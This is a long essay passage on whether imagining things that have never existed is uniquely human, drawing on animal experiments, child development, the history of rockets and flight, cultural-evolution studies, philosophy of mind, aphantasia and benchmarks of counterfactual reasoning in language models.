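Lai and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by connecting the hippocampus to a computer. They recorded which patterns of activity went with which places while rats explored a virtual arena. The computer then moved an object to whatever place a rat's brain activity indicated, and the rats learned to send it to a goal and keep it there without going there. The activity therefore had an effect while representing a place where the rat was not. However, the places were all familiar. Rats may also be able to learn which brain state brings a reward, as they learn to press a lever, without picturing an object at the goal.

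### Looking back at a missed meal

Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for something closer to counterfactual thought about the past. Their rats ran around a circuit of four feeding stations, where a tone at each station signaled how long they would have to wait for food. Each rat had limited time, so it did best by waiting for the quick meals and skipping the slow ones. The researchers focused on times when a rat skipped a quick meal and then found a long wait at the next station.

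On these occasions the rats often looked back at the station they had left, and cells in two parts of the brain repeated activity linked to the choice the rats had missed. The rats were also more likely to accept the long wait, and they then ate in a hurry. They behaved this way less when their own decision had not led to the bad luck. Steiner and Redish concluded that the rats showed signs of regret, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

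But a rat could remember the missed station and value it highly without thinking that it might have stayed there, so nothing the rats did required a calculation like that of Pearl's gardener. Redshaw and Ganea mention that rhesus macaques, like people, are curious about what they would have got from an option they did not take. They suggest that this curiosity could be inborn, because such information is generally useful. If so, an animal could look back without reasoning about how the past might have gone.

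Chimpanzees also seem to care about what somebody else could have done. In another study by Engelmann, which IstoÉ mentions briefly, they were annoyed with a person who failed to give them the reward they expected, but only when the person had a choice. They may have been thinking about the reward the person could have given them, or only judging whether the person was able to give it, which they could see at the time.

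### A bonobo at a tea party

Saving a tool and choosing a path both concern the real world, but a child pretending to pour tea has to keep track of the imaginary tea while knowing that the cup is empty. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports the first controlled test of whether an ape can do this. Kanzi was 43, understood a good deal of spoken English, and also communicated by pointing at symbols on a keyboard.

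An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent, empty cups. She then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug and asked Kanzi where the juice was. Kanzi received no reward or feedback. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) reports that he pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. An ape choosing at random would do at least this well less than 1% of the time.

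Kanzi might have believed that the cups really contained juice, so the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice 14 times out of 18. They also repeated the main test with a pretend grape in one of two jars, and he was right 31 times out of 45.

These checks don't rule out two other explanations. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, Povinelli said that Kanzi may have noticed only that the researcher had left one cup alone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests that Kanzi may have chosen by elimination. He had just seen someone tip out one of two apparently empty cups, so he might have pointed to the other in case it held something he could not see. Gómez's explanation is consistent with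 Kanzi preferring real juice to a cup that might contain a little.

A further test could separate these explanations from pretence. If the experimenter pretended to empty both cups and then to refill one, an ape could not choose correctly by picking the cup she had left alone or the one she had not tipped out. It would have to follow the pretend refill. Kanzi died in March 2025, so other apes will have to take the test.

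Kanzi's upbringing also limits the conclusion. Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona, tells Science Media Centre Spain that Kanzi shows what a bonobo can achieve but not what bonobos normally do. Learning symbols may even have created the ability. That would still mean a bonobo's brain can acquire it with suitable training, which matters for whether human intelligence differs in kind or in degree. It would also fit Dennett's view of words as tools for thinking.

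The test also goes further than earlier work on Kanzi. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports that he could keep track of at least two people he could not see. That task required him to represent only real people who were out of sight, whereas at the tea party he could see that there was no juice. But he had drunk juice from cups many times, so if he was imagining it, he was imagining a familiar thing in a place where it was absent.

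Following someone else's pretend game is easier than inventing one. The psychologist Paul Harris points out in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-olds routinely start such games themselves. Bastos told Science Friday that she had wanted to see whether Kanzi could host his own tea party, but she never had the chance.

The evidence that apes start pretend games comes only from observations. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* recounts a report that Viki, a chimpanzee living with a human family, pulled an imaginary toy on an imaginary string and acted as if it had caught on the furniture. Heidi Lyn and colleagues studied three young bonobos and two young chimpanzees, and Science News reports that one of the chimpanzees, Panpanzee, pretended to pick insects off her body and feed them to a doll. Viki's game is hard to explain as a mistake about a real object, but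 an onlooker can easily think an animal is pretending when it isn't.

### When children can reason about what might have been

Children can also help check what the animal tests measure, since everyone agrees that they will grow up to have the ability. They acquire it gradually. Redshaw and Ganea describe experiments in which changes in 14-month-old infants' pupils suggest that the infants can represent two mutually exclusive possibilities. By two or three, children can join in pretend games and work out where a missing object might be. Most do not reliably prepare for two possible outcomes until between four and six.

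Estimates for counterfactual reasoning vary even more, partly because researchers ask different questions. In one well-known story, a girl walks across a clean floor in muddy shoes. Many three-year-olds say yes when asked whether the floor would be clean if she had taken her shoes off. But a child could answer correctly by using the general rule that people without muddy shoes leave floors clean, without thinking about the events in the story.

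Rafetseder, Schwitalla and Perner (2013) used stories in which the general rule gives the wrong answer. For example, two children walk across a floor in muddy shoes, and the floor would still be dirty if only one of them had taken her shoes off. To work this out, a child has to imagine one event changed and keep the other as it was, as in Pearl's firing-squad example. In the study, children of nine to eleven did about as well as six-year-olds, and only those of twelve to fourteen came close to adults.

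Such stories also test memory and understanding of language. Nyhout and Ganea (2019) used a box that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Sometimes either of two blocks was enough to light the box by itself. Children of four and five could usually say correctly whether the box would have stayed lit without one of the blocks. The problem had much the same structure as the story about the floor, but the children could see all the causes and did not have to guess how people behave.

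The later estimates therefore probably measure how well children can apply counterfactual reasoning to complicated stories, and four or five is a better estimate of the age at which they can first reason counterfactually. A child who fails the floor story may pass the task with the blocks. An ape that fails the tube task may likewise have the ability but be unable to show it there, so a single failure is weak evidence of what a species can do.

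Children's success does not prove that the ability is uniquely human. The story and block tests rely on spoken questions, and no animal has had a comparable chance to answer. Redshaw and Ganea also discuss the idea that words such as "might" help children grasp possibilities they could not grasp before. If so, the human advantage would depend partly on language, as Dennett and Darwin thought.

### Has any animal built a new kind of object?

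None of these tests requires an animal to make anything. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans access to a food apparatus for only a short time, so it helped to make tools beforehand. Depending on the test, the apes needed eight tools, one or none, and they made tools mainly when they needed them. Making tools in advance takes some foresight, but it doesn't require inventing a new type of tool.

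A few animals have also solved problems in ways nobody taught them. One orangutan in the study by Mulcahy and Call brought back the wrong object and then, as Science News reports, reshaped it until it worked like the pipe. It was copying a tool it already knew. One of Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens found a new way to open the box without the stone, but it built nothing and may have found the method by trial and error.

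A New Caledonian crow called Betty once seemed a better candidate. In 2002 Weir and colleagues reported that she had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. Wire was new to her, so she seemed to have thought of the solution herself. But other researchers later found that New Caledonian crows also bend plant stems when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying a habit of her species to an unusual material.

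The best case so far comes from the same species. In 2018 von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows pieces that fitted together but were each too short to reach some food. Four crows joined two pieces and used the longer tool, without training or demonstration. They did this mainly when the food was too far away for a single piece, which suggests that they were not just playing. One later made tools from three and four pieces.

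These crows combined familiar parts into a working tool they had not seen before, which is the kind of composition that the case for continuity needed. It is still unclear whether they pictured the longer tool in advance. A crow that likes to poke things into holes could join two pieces by chance, notice that they move as one, and repeat the action when it needs a longer stick. Darwin's first stone toolmaker might have learned from an accident in much the same way. The chimpanzee Sultan, whom the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied before the First World War, also fitted one cane into another while playing and then ran to reach for some fruit with it.

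Whether the crows' tool was a new kind of object depends on how it is described. It was new as a compound tool, because nobody had reported crows making tools from several parts, but crows in the wild already used long sticks to reach food. No experiment has shown an animal meeting the stricter standard set by the rocket, which requires first composing a new kind of object and then building it.

Most individuals would not meet that standard in an experiment either. Beck and colleagues (2011) gave children a problem much like Betty's, with a straight pipe cleaner and a small bucket at the bottom of a tube. Very few children under five thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook, although nearly all of them could do it after watching an adult. Children of this age can already pretend, prepare for two outcomes and answer simple counterfactual questions, so inventing the hook must need something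 more, which either develops later or depends on what children have learned from others by then.

On this evidence, the weakest part of Walker's claim is any suggestion that only humans represent states that have never occurred. Apes and ravens may well represent future events, rats' brains produce sequences of activity for paths the rats have not taken, and Kanzi seems to have kept track of juice that did not exist. Each result has a rival explanation, but these explanations differ between experiments. For example, learned values could explain why a raven takes a bottle cap, but not why a rat's hippocampus joins two stretches of a maze.

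The experiments are much weaker evidence against the claim that human representations go beyond anything the individual or its lineage has encountered. Nearly everything the animals may have represented was a familiar object, place or event in a new position or order. The crows went furthest, one or two joins beyond what they knew. This looks more like an ability other animals have to a small degree than one they lack completely, so it favours a threshold over the missing mechanism that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli propose.

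That threshold may also have been less abrupt than the gap between humans and living animals suggests. Redshaw and Ganea cite archaeological evidence that *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species, made tools from several parts around 500,000 years ago. If the species were still alive, researchers could test its members with the forked tube and the pipe cleaner, and the gap might look much smaller.

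## Whether imagining a thing helps to bring it about

Walker says that rockets exist partly because people imagined them. That would be wrong if people invent things the way a crow could, by joining two sticks by accident and only then finding out what the longer tool can do. People might still picture their machines, but the pictures would make no difference to what got built. Rocketry is a good test because several of its pioneers drew or wrote down what they had in mind before they could build it.

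### From moon stories to a working rocket

In the mid-sixteenth century Conrad Haas, a military engineer in Transylvania, drew rockets with several stages, each firing after the one below had burned out. Space rockets now work this way. But historians found his manuscript only in 1961, four years after the first satellite, so his drawings probably contributed little or nothing to the development of space rockets.

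Jules Verne's novel *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865) resembles later spaceflight much less but had far more influence. In the story, a cannon about 270 metres long fires three men into space at about 11 kilometres per second. Reaching that speed inside the barrel would press them into the floor with a force of more than 20,000 times their weight. Even so, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, thought Verne had probably given him the idea of space travel.

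In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published calculations of what a rocket would need to leave the Earth. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a rocket gains a speed of u × ln(M/m), where u is the speed of its exhaust, M is its mass with fuel and m is its mass without. Staying in orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second, which gives these results:

| Rocket | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass with fuel ÷ mass without |
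|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary powder rocket | 0.3 | 380 billion |
| Powder rocket with a better nozzle | 2.4 | 28 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4 | 7.4 |

Nobody could reach orbit just by making an ordinary powder rocket bigger. Tsiolkovsky, who never built a rocket, worked out on paper which change would matter most and recommended liquid hydrogen and oxygen.

The two powder speeds in the table come from Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, who also began with fiction. American Heritage reports that in 1898, when Goddard was fifteen, the *Boston Post* serialised a version of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* that moved the Martian invasion to the Boston area. In October 1899, while cutting dead branches from a cherry tree, he imagined a device that could climb to Mars.

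The device Goddard pictured was a weight whirling around a shaft, not a rocket. He thought the weight would produce lift if it moved faster at the top of its path than at the bottom. This cannot work, and his models failed. He then tested Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, with small devices that hung from rubber bands or floated in a brook, and concluded that he needed to study physics. He found the means to reach the goal he had imagined through failure and study.

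Most of this story comes from an autobiographical sketch that Goddard wrote in 1927, after he had flown a rocket. Clark University's *Oct. 19, 1899* (2019) quotes his diary entry for that day, in which he noted trimming a large cherry tree. Hindsight may have made the moment more dramatic. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man*, he called 19 October "Anniversary Day" in his later diaries, and he spent thirty years trying to make the idea work, a persistence that an early goal would explain.

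Around 1915 Goddard measured the exhaust speed of ordinary powder rockets and found that it was low. He fitted a type of nozzle that the Swedish engineer Gustaf de Laval had designed for steam turbines, and the exhaust came out about eight times as fast. Clark University dates his experiments with liquid fuel from 1921 and his first successful engine from 1923. He tested engines on fixed racks before he launched a rocket from his aunt's farm in March 1926. It flew for two and a half seconds and rose about 12 metres. He had put the engine at the top because he expected this to keep the rocket steady. The placement did not help, and his later rockets had the engine at the bottom.

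Astronauts walked on the Moon only 43 years after that launch, as Clark University's *Robert Goddard anniversary begins its historic climb* notes, but others did much of the work in between. The physicist Hermann Oberth, who had read Verne as a boy, published his own plans for liquid-fuelled space rockets in 1923. A German team led by his admirer Wernher von Braun then developed the V-2, which reached space in 1944. The German army paid for the rocket's development because it wanted a weapon.

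### Thinking and testing at Kitty Hawk

Fixed wings were an old idea when the Wright brothers began work. George Cayley had drawn an aircraft with fixed wings in 1799, and Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s before a crash killed him. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and the Wrights wanted a better method. In 1899 Wilbur was idly twisting a long cardboard box when he realized that twisting a pair of wings the same way would tip an aircraft to one side. The brothers tried it on a kite that summer, and it worked.

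Other discoveries came from things going wrong. After their 1901 glider produced too little lift, the Wrights tested wings in a wind tunnel and used their measurements to design the next glider's wings. The 1902 glider flew well at Kitty Hawk, in North Carolina, but in some turns it slid towards the lower wing and spun into the sand, which neither brother had foreseen. Orville thought a movable rudder might correct this. They built one and made several hundred glides that autumn, and the glider turned under control. The brothers had imagined twisting the wings before any test, but they thought of the movable rudder only because tests had exposed a problem.

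### Improvement that nobody foresees

Researchers who study cultural evolution, or how skills and ideas change as people pass them on, can explain much invention without assuming foresight. People copy tools imperfectly, sometimes combine them, and keep the versions that work best. After many generations, a tool can be very good even if none of its makers knew why.

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, describes how the sound holes of the violin's ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes over several centuries, which doubled the power efficiency of the instruments' air resonance. Over two more centuries the holes grew about 30% longer, and the power rose by roughly another 60%. Copying errors could explain changes this slow if people kept the more powerful instruments. Derex accepts that makers may also have experimented on purpose.

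People can also follow a procedure without understanding it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of cooks who prepare manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, without knowing what some of the steps are for. The paper argues that such people may get stuck when circumstances change. For instance, a cook who has to use a different plant does not know which steps she can safely skip.

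Inventors build on earlier machines, but they can still use foresight. *Complexity and technological evolution* reports the historian George Basalla's argument that engines, electric motors and transistors all built on earlier inventions. Goddard also took his nozzle from an earlier invention, the steam turbine, but he did so because he could work out what it would do for a rocket.

### The wheel experiment

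In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment on whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it better. They asked 140 students in Lille, France, to make a wheel roll down a one-metre slope as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. A wheel gains speed more easily when its weights are close to the hub, but it gets a better start if the top and right-hand weights are further out. The best arrangement is therefore a compromise.

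The students worked in chains of five and did not meet. Each had five attempts. They chose the weights' positions on a computer, and an experimenter moved the real weights. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The students earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's, so they had a reason to pass good arrangements along. Afterwards they looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

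In 14 of the chains, students passed on only their arrangements. On their last attempt, the first people in these chains averaged about 124 metres per hour and the fifth people about 146, equivalent to cutting the time for the slope from 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour. Average test scores barely changed, from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5, where guessing would have given 3.3.

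In the other 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 got one about placing them unevenly, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that was no use. Students who received half of the explanation tried a narrower range of wheels. They understood that half better than students who received no theory, but they understood the other half worse.

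The wheels therefore improved while scores on the test did not. But many of the students' arrangements had the weight towards the top right, where it helps, so they were not choosing at random. A rough sense of how wheels behave probably sped up the search.

Two later teams questioned the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post by a member of a team in Lyon, points out that "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon team built its own wheel and wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option. It found that understanding rose along with speed.

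Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, and the quality of the theories rose over the first four people in each chain. Better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores were unrelated to theory quality or speed, perhaps because the test asked people to compare wheels, whereas they had been practising building them. It is unclear whether better theories led to faster wheels or the reverse, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also has a better example to learn from.

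Copying may involve more understanding than the contrast between the two suggests. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a brain-imaging study, reports that the brain areas people use to reason about tools are also active when they watch someone make a tool or teach how to make one.

### Inventing something with no predecessor

None of these experiments could show how people invent a new kind of thing, because every participant began with a wheel and all 20,736 arrangements were wheels. Nobody could add a motor, for example. Högberg and colleagues make this objection themselves, arguing that an experiment with no room for invention cannot test for it.

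Derex also now distinguishes improving a device from putting a new natural effect to use. A student who set the weights at random would have one chance in 20,736 of finding the best wheel, but Derex puts the chance of building a bow by accident at effectively zero. A bent branch springs back, but it is no help in getting food until someone combines it with a string and an arrow, and a person with no idea of a bow has no reason to combine them.

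People do discover some new effects by luck. Derex suggests that people who carried fire around to clear land would have had more chances to notice that it cooks food and hardens wood. For effects with no immediate use, he thinks people probably need to reason about causes and accept drawbacks now for possible benefits later, perhaps by mental time travel. Foresight may matter even for simple objects. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people made baskets, and suggests that beginners could plan and build their first basket because they could predict the effects of their actions.

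Goddard's rocket of 1926 fits this account well. It rose 12 metres, while military powder rockets had flown nearly three kilometres a century earlier. Anyone who kept only the best-performing rockets would have discarded his. It was worth developing only for what it might become, which Goddard knew mainly from calculation. Natural selection could not have favoured it for that potential. Copying and luck still explain a good deal, including gunpowder rockets and his supply of liquid oxygen, which industry had learned to make for other purposes.

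### Does it matter what a thought is about?

Even if Goddard's thoughts led to his rocket, it may not have mattered what they were about. When he imagined a journey to Mars, his brain was in some physical state, and states of his brain moved his hand when he drew a design. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) that this leaves a separate mental property with nothing to do. His argument, known as causal exclusion, starts from three assumptions:

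1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. A mental property, such as being a thought about Mars, depends on a physical property of the brain but is not identical with it.
3. Actions do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a man's death does when two bullets hit his heart at once.

If the state of Goddard's brain was enough to move his hand, then the fact that his thought was about Mars had no effect. Kim avoided this conclusion by rejecting the second assumption for thoughts that guide action. He held that their mental properties must reduce to physical ones.

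Walker avoids part of the problem, since she regards imagination as physical. But a physical thing can have a meaning that has no influence on its effects. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would still break if she sang nonsense at the same pitch.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to tell such cases apart. On his interventionist account, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. Changing the meaning of the soprano's words while keeping the sound the same would not save the glass, so the meaning did not cause the breakage. But if Goddard had imagined seeing Mars more clearly instead of going there, he might well have worked on telescopes. If slightly different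 nerve cells had carried the same thought, he would presumably still have worked on rockets. The content of his thought therefore made a difference to what he built.

Michael Baumgartner, another philosopher, objected that nobody can change a thought without also changing the brain state it depends on, so every such intervention has a second route to the outcome. Woodward replied that a thought and its physical basis are not separate enough to count as two routes. Similarly, a diner who refuses to pay more than £50 for a meal is responding to the total, even though the total cannot change unless the price of some dish does.

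Kim could answer that this shows only what Goddard's actions depended on, not what produced them. But Walker's claim that rockets exist partly because people imagined them requires only dependence. She also says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that life changes the probabilities of what can exist and that imagination changes them further, which suggests she does not think imagining a thing guarantees that it will exist.

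Woodward's test gives different results for one person's imagination and for everyone's. Without Goddard's ambition, no rocket would have flown from his aunt's farm in 1926, but astronauts would probably still have reached the Moon, because Tsiolkovsky and Oberth arrived at liquid-fuelled rockets independently. Testing whether rockets depend on imagination in general would mean removing everyone's ability to imagine new machines while leaving the rest of history unchanged. Such a change is hard even to describe, because people without that ability might never have had the industry that made liquid oxygen. The evidence that imagination made a difference is therefore better for particular decisions, such as persisting with liquid fuel, than for the existence of rockets.

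### Walker's question about experience

Walker also connected her rocket example with consciousness. Because nobody can observe another person's experience from outside, she proposed in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview to ask whether some things can happen only because physical systems with subjective experience exist. If so, consciousness has physical consequences, and scientists could study it through them. She said she did not know the answer, but suggested that imagination may be an example.

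The rocket does not settle her question, because it shows at most that Goddard's representation of a journey to Mars had effects, and a representation need not be conscious. A rat's brain, for example, may represent a path the rat is not aware of. Walker would also have to show that an unconscious representation of the same journey could not have had the same effects.

Kim thought that beliefs and intentions could be defined by what they do, and so reduced to whatever in the brain does those things. But he did not think this would work for the felt quality of an experience, such as how red looks. If he was right, the way it felt to imagine Mars may have had no effect, even though the thought did.

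### Inventors without a mind's eye

Some people cannot picture things at will, which allows a partial test. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015. Perhaps one person in a hundred has no visual imagery, and a few more have very little. When people with no imagery try to picture an apple, they know what it looks like but see nothing. Many of them still have visual dreams, so they specifically lack voluntary imagery.

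People with aphantasia, who report little or no visual imagery, differ from others in their imagery itself and not just in how they describe it. If one eye sees red stripes and the other sees green ones, people usually see one pattern at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2018 that people with aphantasia showed almost none of this effect. In 2022 a group including both researchers found that most people's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright shape, but found no sign of this in people with aphantasia.

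People with aphantasia can still plan and invent. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, has no mind's eye, but he helped develop standard methods for modelling curved surfaces on a computer and covering them with textures. The animator Glen Keane, who designed the heroine of Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, also says he cannot visualise, and finds out what a character looks like by drawing. People with aphantasia tend to give fewer sensory details when they describe future events, but they can still say what might happen.

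Catmull's work shows that people can bring about things they have not first seen in the mind's eye. Walker's claim therefore holds only if "imagining" includes other ways of representing a thing, such as words, sketches or a sense of how parts fit together in space. Tsiolkovsky's formula also represents a rocket that did not exist, and people can use it without picturing the rocket.

Aphantasia does not show that invention is possible without conscious experience. Catmull saw no pictures, but he was awake and aware of his reasoning. The philosopher Bence Nanay has argued that some people with aphantasia may have unconscious visual imagery. If so, they offer something closer to the comparison Walker needs, between a person with a conscious image and a person with a similar unconscious one. But if both could solve the same problem, it would still be unclear whether the second had used the unconscious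 image or some other, conscious thought.

### What this means for moral status

Many philosophers hold that a being matters morally for its own sake if it can feel pleasure or pain, even if it cannot invent anything. A newborn baby has never planned a machine but can certainly suffer, and a hen may suffer whether or not she can think of building a fence. Inventing something does not prove that a being is conscious unless the invention required experience, and the rocket does not show that any invention does. An invention that did require experience would be evidence that its inventor was conscious, but not that the inventor could feel pain.

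Representing the future may still affect how a being can be harmed. Peter Singer argues in *Practical Ethics* that killing a being with preferences about its own future is wrong in a way that killing a being without them is not. By this standard, Goddard at seventeen had something to lose that a hen probably lacks, because he hoped to build a device that could reach Mars. His death would have frustrated that hope just as much if he had been unable to picture the device.

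## Whether machines imagine what has never existed

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Walker put the AI that people want to build on the human side of her contrast. In 2021 this was a hope rather than a description of any existing program. If a machine can imagine a new thing and help bring it about, humans are not the only complex system that does so, and the last of the four statements in the claim is false. Machines are also easier to study than crows in some ways, because researchers can repeat a test thousands of times and look inside the program while it runs.

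### The argument that AI only looks back

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from data about the past, whereas people form theories that go beyond the data, or even contradict it, and then act to test them. Their argument is aimed mainly at large language models, which learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word, and which write by predicting one word after another.

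A language model from early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion words or parts of words. Felin and Holweg estimate that a person reading day and night would need about 164,000 years to read that much. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in her first five years, but she says things that nobody has said to her. Felin and Holweg infer that children go beyond what they hear, much as a scientist builds a theory from little evidence. They think a model does something closer to translation, rewording what people have already written.

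They illustrate this by imagining a language model trained in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo, on everything written up to then. Nearly all the astronomy in its texts puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, so its output would describe Galileo as deluded. The texts also contain much astrology, some of it by the great astronomer Tycho Brahe. The model could not distinguish Galileo's belief, which was unpopular but true, from Brahe's, which was popular but false.

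Felin and Holweg's longest example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who fitted their beliefs to the evidence should have agreed with him. They call a belief that goes beyond the evidence a data-belief asymmetry, and they value it because it leads the believer to look for different evidence. The Wright brothers concluded from their theory of flight that they had to solve the problem of steering, so they studied how birds hold their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had studied how much birds weigh.

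Felin and Holweg extend the criticism to theories of the brain such as active inference. They regard these theories as tied to the past because an agent in them tries to avoid surprise. This is unfair, because such an agent can also act to learn something new. A hen that searches the short grass to find out whether it has any grain is already running a small experiment.

Felin and Holweg do not think humans are exceptional. They hold that all organisms solve problems by looking ahead, and they mention that even fruit flies start doing things that nothing in their surroundings can explain. They therefore separate living things from computers, while Walker groups humans with AI. Walker would agree with them about theories, however. She says in her interview that explanations have causal power because people who had them could build technologies that changed the world. Felin and Holweg allow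 that future AI might reason in the way they now attribute only to living things.

### Old material and new combinations

Galileo is a poor example of belief without evidence. In 1610 he saw through his telescope that moons circle Jupiter, and soon afterwards he saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which the old astronomy could not explain. Most people who had only read the books also thought that the Earth stood still. Galileo's advantage was that he could observe the sky through a telescope, and a human reader in 1633 without one would have done little better than the model.

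The flight example has a different weakness, which Felin and Holweg partly acknowledge when they say they picked it with hindsight. People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also believed something against the evidence, and some persisted for decades. Unlike them, the Wrights tested their ideas and changed them when the tests went badly, so believing something against the evidence was at most half of the ability.

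Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, thinks a model can hold a contrary belief if somebody asks it to. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, gave the answer that an ordinary table is not conscious. When Hunter told it to answer as a creative scientist, its answer was that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. But Felin and Holweg measure a belief by how ready somebody is to act on it, and a model that will argue for whatever the user wants has not risked anything on its answer.

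*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) continues the debate in separate short essays. Felin writes that researchers in Zurich have built real versions of the 1633 model, called Ranke-4B, using only texts from before cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. He thinks these models merely repeat the dominant beliefs of their time, but he gives no measurements, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies resembling earlier successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally do best of all. This is good evidence about tools that rank companies by past patterns, but weaker evidence about a program that can propose something new and test it.

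Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar, replies that people also learn only from the past. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most innovation combines existing knowledge, and that the Wrights drew on thirty years of other people's attempts. Walker's own assembly theory implies the same. A machine could therefore recombine what it learned into something nobody has ever produced, just as a person could.

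Felin answers that there are far too many combinations for this to explain invention. Something has to pick out the few worth trying, and he thinks people use a theory to do it. Csaszar proposes search instead. Chess programs can judge positions fairly roughly and still play better than any human because they examine so many. Csaszar accepts that a program needs a clear measure of success to learn this way, which chess provides and business mostly does not. If he is right, machines should find new things mainly where they, or somebody else, can reliably tell good results from bad ones.

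### Changing a familiar fact

Felin and Holweg report that language models did much worse on a slightly reworded version of a well-known puzzle, as one would expect if the models had memorised the answer. Researchers can check for memorisation by altering a fact that every model has learned. For example, they can ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer correctly, a model has to keep one fact it has learned, that the tower is in Paris, and set aside another, that Paris is in France.

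*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and other leading models of the time made two kinds of mistake on such questions. Sometimes they ignored the supposition and answered from stored facts, which here would give France. At other times they followed the supposition blindly and might, for example, place Lyon in Italy as well, although the supposition did not mention Lyon. Extra training on altered facts often helped only a little and could make the models worse at ordinary factual questions.

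*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on computer code, where anyone can check an answer by running the program. A program might double a user's number, add a secret number and print the total. If it printed 7 when the user typed 2, the secret number must be 3, so it would have printed 13 if the user had typed 5. Working this out takes the same three steps as the gardener's calculation about her tomato plant. If the question gives the secret number, the first step is unnecessary, and the other two are what Pearl would call doing rather than imagining.

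Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were nearly perfect on the easier type of coding question, but two of them, QwQ-32B and o4-mini, got fewer than half of the harder type right. Non-reasoning models mostly scored below 10% on the harder questions when the programs contained loops that repeat until some condition changes, though they could exceed 70% on the easier ones.

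Pearl's levels would lead us to expect this gap. But it does not necessarily mean that the models lack a separate ability, because working backwards through a loop takes people a lot of work too. They may have to try many starting values to find the one that fits, whereas running the program forwards takes a single pass. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) sets the same three-step problem in artificial data, so that familiar facts cannot sway the model and it does not have to follow any code.

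*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes this difficulty to models' training, which shows them only what happened and never what would have happened otherwise. But people have never observed what would have happened otherwise either, so this cannot be the whole difference between them and models. Models also learn from novels, alternative histories and arguments about missed penalties, all of which describe things that did not occur.

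More recent models can sustain a supposition over a long answer, though not reliably. In *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues put 220 open questions to six models, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked whether each answer supported the causal links it contained and scored it against a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 did best with an average of 64.62%, and GLM-5.1 came last with 51.99%. The answers often read well even when they skipped steps or drifted away from the supposition.

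These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the main results include no human score. OpenAI made both the grader and the best performer, GPT-5.5, so the grader might have favoured it. Wang and colleagues also took their questions from public websites, including Quora and the *What If* pages of the webcomic *xkcd*, and although they reworded them, the models may have been trained on the original discussions. The first of the two scores measures whether an answer makes its reasoning explicit, and nobody can check how a world without smartphones would have turned out.

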